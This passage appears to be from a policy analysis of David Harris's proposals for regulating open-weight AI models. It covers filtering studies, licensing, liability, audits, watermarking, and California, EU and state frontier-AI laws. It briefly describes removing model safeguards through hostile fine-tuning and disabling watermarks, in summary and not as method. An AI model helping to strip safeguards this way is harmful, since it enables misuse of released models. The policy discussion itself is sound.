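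Harris accepts much of this and suggests publicly funded computing and antimonopoly rules as other ways to spread access. These could help smaller companies and universities build models, but they wouldn't give outsiders the same freedom to inspect the largest companies' models.

### Open models in 2026

If open models are far behind closed ones, releasing them adds little danger, but independent researchers can't study the abilities that only closed models have. In 2025 the gap between them was small and kept changing. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's, new closed models pulled ahead within months, and a DeepSeek update then nearly caught up.

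By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. A closed developer's safeguards therefore help only for a limited time, until people can download a similar model. That time is still useful if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the new models can exploit.

Meta, Harris's original target, has become less committed to openness. It released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but in July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it launched the model Muse Spark without publishing the weights, and said it hoped to open later versions.

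An open model can add to cyberattacks even if it is less capable than the best closed models, because it might make familiar attacks cheaper. Harris wrote in 2023 that the FBI had already reported people using open-weight models to create malware. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who can afford 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000 will break in ten times instead of once, on average.

The developer of an open-weight model couldn't cut off that attacker's access. The developer of a closed model could, but the attacker might then buy access from someone else. The harm that open models add therefore depends partly on how hard and expensive it would be to buy that access.

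### Can a model resist harmful changes?

Harris would allow a release if the developer could show that nobody can repurpose the model for harm. When he called for a pause on releases, he said more precisely that removing the safety features shouldn't take "significantly less effort or cost" than training a similar model from scratch. Most safeguards fall well short of this standard because developers add them at the end of training, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights.

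Developers can instead try to keep that knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), a study by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and others, tested this approach. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

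The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This result is better than Harris predicted. He had expected fine-tuning to undo such filtering, though he thought filtering would still slow people down.

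However, it doesn't meet his standard. The largest attack used roughly 0.05% as much text as the original training, which used about 550 billion tokens. An attacker might succeed with 1% and still save nearly all the cost of training a new model. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. The study covered only one subject, in fairly small models.

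Filtering seems to work less well for images. Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that a team led by Ana-Maria Cretu tested more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children in training data, which caught about 94% of them. In a dataset with 50 million such pictures, about 3 million would remain. The team then trained image models on filtered and unfiltered data and prompted them for children wearing glasses, a harmless substitute for abuse images. Users needed at most about ten extra attempts to get such a picture from the models trained on filtered data.

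Filtering also had side effects, such as making the women in pictures of "mother" look noticeably older. The results probably differ from those in *Deep Ignorance* because of the kind of knowledge involved. Expertise about biological threats is rare and specialised, so removing it leaves a large gap, but an image model can learn what children look like from ordinary photographs and combine that with other things it has learned. Thiel similarly wrote that the abuse images in Stable Diffusion's training data might not have drastically changed what it could produce. Removing them would still spare the victims from having their images used, but it wouldn't make the model safe to release by Harris's standard.

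## The binding rules Harris proposes and what became law

Harris wants open-weight and closed models to have the same legal duties once they pass a threshold of risk, which is what he means by "no exemptions". In his 2023 article on regulation, he wrote that he had set out to find rules specific to open-weight models and ended up seeing "very little need" for them. Nearly every rule he could think of also made sense for closed models, though developers of closed models would find it much easier to comply.

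His first recommendation doesn't fit this. He asked for a pause on all new open-weight releases, but not closed ones, until developers had met his other requirements and made their safeguards hard to remove. During the pause, governments would set a legal deadline for social networks and other distribution channels to label AI content. As he worded it, the pause had no size threshold, so it would have applied even to a small model that translates menus, although he said elsewhere in the article that he favoured tiers.

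### Can an equal rule amount to a ban?

Any developer can register a model, describe its training data or pay for an audit before release, but one who has published the weights can't cut off abusive users, however harmless the model is. Open-weight developers would also struggle to meet Harris's labelling rule. He wanted any AI system without robust labels to be shut down by a deadline, and sites like Hugging Face to stop distributing open-weight systems that lacked them. He also wrote that he knew of no open-weight developer whose watermarks users couldn't easily disable.

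His standard for ending the pause was just as hard to meet. If a model cost $1 million to train and its safeguards cost $1,000 to remove, removing them would have to become hundreds of times more expensive before the developer could release the model. Together, his proposals would therefore have banned most open-weight releases in 2023, at least for a time.

That doesn't make them wrong. A carmaker can't sell a car that fails a crash test, but that doesn't make the test a ban on carmakers. It matters whether a duty depends on how dangerous a model is or on how much control the developer keeps over it. Some open-weight models will pass if the law requires a developer to show that a model gives little help with weapons even after hostile fine-tuning, but no open-weight model, including the menu translator, will meet a requirement that the developer monitor every user.

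Harris replies that low-risk models would fall below the threshold, that developers could release the others after showing they were safe, and that public AI infrastructure would spread access in the meantime. He suggests building on the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) objects that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed ones and give other countries the lead in open models. Even rules that treat both kinds alike could have some of this effect, because open models earn so little. According to Mozilla figures in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4% of the revenue. That is roughly a twelfth of what closed models earn for the same amount of work,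 so a fixed compliance cost would take a much larger share of open-model developers' revenue.

### What his thresholds would catch

Harris offered five criteria for a higher-risk model, as a starting point that a standards body could adjust. Any one of them would be enough:

- training with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the data is mainly biological sequences
- a training cost above $100,000
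- more than 10 billion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights
- better results than current models on tests of capability or risk
- the ability to make highly realistic images, audio or video

Meta's Llama 2 shows how differently the first three work. A common estimate of the operations used in training is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to run through the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they trained on 2 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the version with 7 billion parameters took 8.4 × 10^22 operations and the one with 70 billion took 8.4 × 10^23.

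They report 184,320 hours of graphics processor (GPU) use for the smaller model and 1,720,320 for the larger, but no cost in dollars. The table assumes $1.50 per GPU hour.

| Harris's test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations | No (about 0.08% of the limit) | No (about 0.8%) |
| Over $100,000 | Yes (about $276,000) | Yes (about $2.6 million) |
| Over 10 billion parameters | No | Yes |

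The assumed price hardly affects the cost result. The smaller model passes $100,000 at any price above 54 cents an hour, and the larger one at any price above 6 cents. Electricity alone for the four sizes of Llama 2 cost about $158,000, according to *A Survey* (2024), a review of hardware and software design for language models. The largest size used just over half the GPU time, so its share was about $82,000.

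The computing test would also have missed open-weight models released much later. Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, uses 17 billion parameters for each token, and *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) reports that it was trained on about 40 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the limit. Meta's biggest open-weight release, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, reached about 38% of the limit.

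A model needs to meet only one criterion, so the loosest one determines how many models the system covers. Harris's threshold is in effect a $100,000 rule, which would cover many start-ups and university labs. It would also cover more models each year as computing gets cheaper, unless the standards body kept raising it. A regulator could perhaps register that many models but could hardly examine them all before release. It would make more sense to require registration at the low threshold and a licence only at a much higher one.

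The criterion for realistic media is easier to defend because it would cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator Harris pursued. That model caused harm with far less computing power than a leading language model uses.

### Licensing

Under Harris's plan, developers would register every model above the threshold, including those already released. A regulator could block a release that failed its tests, and could revoke the licence of a developer that kept breaking the rules.

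Senator Kennedy asked Harris at the hearing what good a licence would do. Harris answered that lawyers and doctors need one and lose it if they violate their profession's code, and that he saw no reason to treat technology differently. Kennedy then asked what the code should contain. According to Hendrix's transcript, Harris said that AI systems should be designed so that they can't harm people, don't discriminate and don't give harmful advice.

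These are aims, and a regulator would need tests. When Kennedy asked whether the government would have to set up an agency, Harris mentioned a proposal by Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, for a malpractice regime covering AI engineers. He had given a more direct answer in his 2023 article, where he proposed a "nimble regulatory body" with the power to stop a release. The comparison with doctors also fits his plan poorly, because a medical licence certifies a person, while he wants approval for each model. Blumenthal's comparison with drug approval later in the hearing fits better.

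The main objection to licensing is that it may not control the capability. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. An American licensing law wouldn't stop anyone from downloading a leading Chinese model, but it could still bind American hosts and cloud companies.

In July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). Such a ban would be blunter than Harris's rules because it would depend on where a model came from rather than what it can do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Anthropic and Nvidia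 also opposed blanket bans on open-weight models and urged regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026).

### Liability

Harris proposes making developers liable for harm from negligence and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", in which he includes every risk in his article, from scams to biological weapons. Hosts and cloud companies would share the liability.

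Suppose a release will probably cause $4 million of harm, and $1 million of extra testing would halve it. A developer liable for the harm would save $2 million in damages by paying for the testing, while one that isn't liable would save nothing. Liability also leaves the developer free to find the cheapest way of preventing harm, which a detailed safety rule might not.

Liability is harder to assign when someone other than the developer has altered the model. GPT-4Chan, the hate-speech model Harris described, was built on a model from the nonprofit EleutherAI. That use was certainly foreseeable, but it is much less clear that EleutherAI should pay for it. If foreseeability were enough for liability, few developers could afford to release a capable open-weight model. Courts could also require proof that the developer was careless, but they would then need a standard of reasonable care, which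 Harris doesn't supply. Toner warned Kennedy that the nearest precedent, liability for insecure software, hadn't worked especially well.

California's legislature tried a much narrower version. Its bill SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, a thousand times Harris's figure. Mehta Stein and Harris (2025) point out in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* that it would have held companies liable only for mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a working group for a report, which had nothing substantial on liability. Mehta Stein and Harris compared this to tobacco companies' delaying tactics. The comparison seems too harsh, since they also thought readers could take the report as support for several pending bills, including one on safety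 at the leading AI companies that became law in autumn 2025.

Harris told Blumenthal that liability, licensing, registration and provenance data would deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks. But liability works better for fraud or sexual deepfakes than for a catastrophe, unless the law also requires insurance, because a company can lose no more than it owns. If a company worth $1 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million. Provenance data helps with deepfakes but does almost nothing about weapons. Testing before release could help with both, though the testers would be looking for different things.

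### Audits, incident reports and provenance data

In the audits Harris proposes, company staff would first try to make the model misbehave, and outside testers would then do the same. Testers would have to fine-tune an open-weight model as a hostile user might. Vetted researchers would also get access before release, except where a model might help produce highly dangerous biological or chemical weapons. The main weakness is that users keep finding new ways to alter a model after it has been audited. An auditor that the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient.

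The incident-reporting rule would require a developer that discovered a flaw to tell a government authority, which would warn other developers. This could help a lot with jailbreaks that work on several models. Keeping the reports confidential would answer most of the usual objection, that disclosure helps competitors and attackers. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* makes a similar complaint about California's transparency reports. Open-weight developers see little of how people use their models, so hosts and cloud companies would need to report too.

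Provenance data can take several forms. A generator can attach a signed record of an image's origin, but a screenshot loses the record. It can also hide a pattern in the pixels, which is harder to remove. A company can also keep a database of digital fingerprints of everything its model produces, so that others can check suspicious files against it. When Kennedy asked whether any company was giving the public proper notice, Harris named Google DeepMind's hidden watermark, SynthID, which he said "looks good," though he hadn't tested it.

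People who run an open-weight model themselves can often switch off its watermark. Harris wrote that in some image generators this took deleting a single line of code. He also wanted regulators to refuse any system that people could use to remove watermarks from other content. That rule is far too broad, because it could cover almost any good image editor or rewriting tool.

His proposal to label authentic content avoids some of this. If cameras and phones sign genuine photographs, the method doesn't depend on cooperation from people who make fakes. But a missing signature proves little while most genuine photographs lack one, so it works only if many manufacturers and platforms adopt it.

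### California's deepfake laws in court

Harris worked on two California bills about election deepfakes. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive posts, and AB 2839 applied to the people who distributed them. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, AB 2839 banned knowingly spreading certain materially deceptive election content with malice in the 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. Harris told the senators on 17 September 2024 that he hoped the governor would sign the bills, and Newsom signed both that day.

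Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody of Kamala Harris with an AI-generated voice, sued within minutes. Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 on 2 October, a month before the presidential election. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), he also ruled against AB 2655 on 5 August 2025, in a case that Elon Musk's company X had joined.

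His final ruling on AB 2839 came later that month. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running account by Kohls's lawyers, says he found that the law discriminated by viewpoint and went much further than protecting elections required. It also says that the state hadn't shown that fact-checking and replies would fail, that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke", and that California couldn't say whether Kohls's own video broke the law. The state appealed in September 2025, and the plaintiffs filed their answer in March 2026. They argue that Section 230, the federal liability shield for online services, overrides AB 2655.

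The problem extends beyond California. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge ruled for a political committee accused of breaking a new deepfake law. Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* says there were still no federal rules on AI in elections before that year's midterms.

Disclosure rules have done better so far. California also requires AI companies to describe their training data, another of Harris's proposals. A district court refused xAI's request to suspend that law, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, though a refusal at that stage doesn't settle whether the law is valid. But facts about a product are easier to regulate than political speech, which suggests that Harris's provenance rules have better prospects than his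 deepfake bills.

### The provenance law and what California left out

AB 3211, a provenance bill that CITED sponsored in 2024, failed in the state senate. Its successor, AB 853, became law in October 2025. Liebert and Harris (2025) explain in *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together* that AB 853 requires large social networks, messaging apps and search engines to identify AI-generated content, and requires makers of phones and cameras to let users add provenance data.

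From 2027, the law as signed also bars sites that offer open-weight models for download from knowingly providing generators that fail to add the disclosures California requires. This provision applies to the host, which can comply, and is close to Harris's demand that repositories stop distributing such generators.

Liebert and Harris welcomed the year's laws but said it wasn't time for a "victory lab". They regretted that the legislature hadn't banned the sale of precise location data or made platforms pay when they harm children, and that it had shelved a bill on automated decisions about jobs and housing. They didn't mention licensing or open-weight models. Harris had given Blumenthal part of the reason a year earlier, saying that licensing, registration and liability would be too costly for a state with a budget deficit to enforce, and politically harder in the technology industry's home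 state.

### How the new laws treat open-weight models

| Rules | Who they cover | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Harris's 2023 proposal | Any model that meets one of five criteria | Registration, licence, liability, audits, incident reports, provenance data |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | Documentation and a training-data summary; testing and incident reports for the riskiest |
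| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028, among other duties |

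The New York details come from The Paypers' November 2026 report "New York RAISE Act", and the details of the Illinois audit rule come from Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI".

The final European act only partly reflects Harris's position on open-source AI. He told the senators that companies had pushed very hard for a full exemption, and the act gives a partial one. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and business customers. It must still summarise its training data and have a copyright policy.

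The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the act presumes of any model above 10^25 operations. By the estimates above, the largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds that threshold and Llama 4 Scout does not. The EU therefore applies Harris's principle only to the most powerful models. It also makes the exemption depend on the licence, which he considers irrelevant to how dangerous a model is.

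California's SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. It counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deploying it, so publishing the weights triggers the same duties as opening a chatbot to the public. But the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. Few open-weight developers meet both conditions, so although the law provides the equal treatment Harris wanted, it seldom affects the models he worries about.

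None of these laws requires a licence before release, and the three state laws don't give victims the broad right to compensation that Harris wants. In September 2025 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley introduced part of their framework as a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Congress has not passed it.
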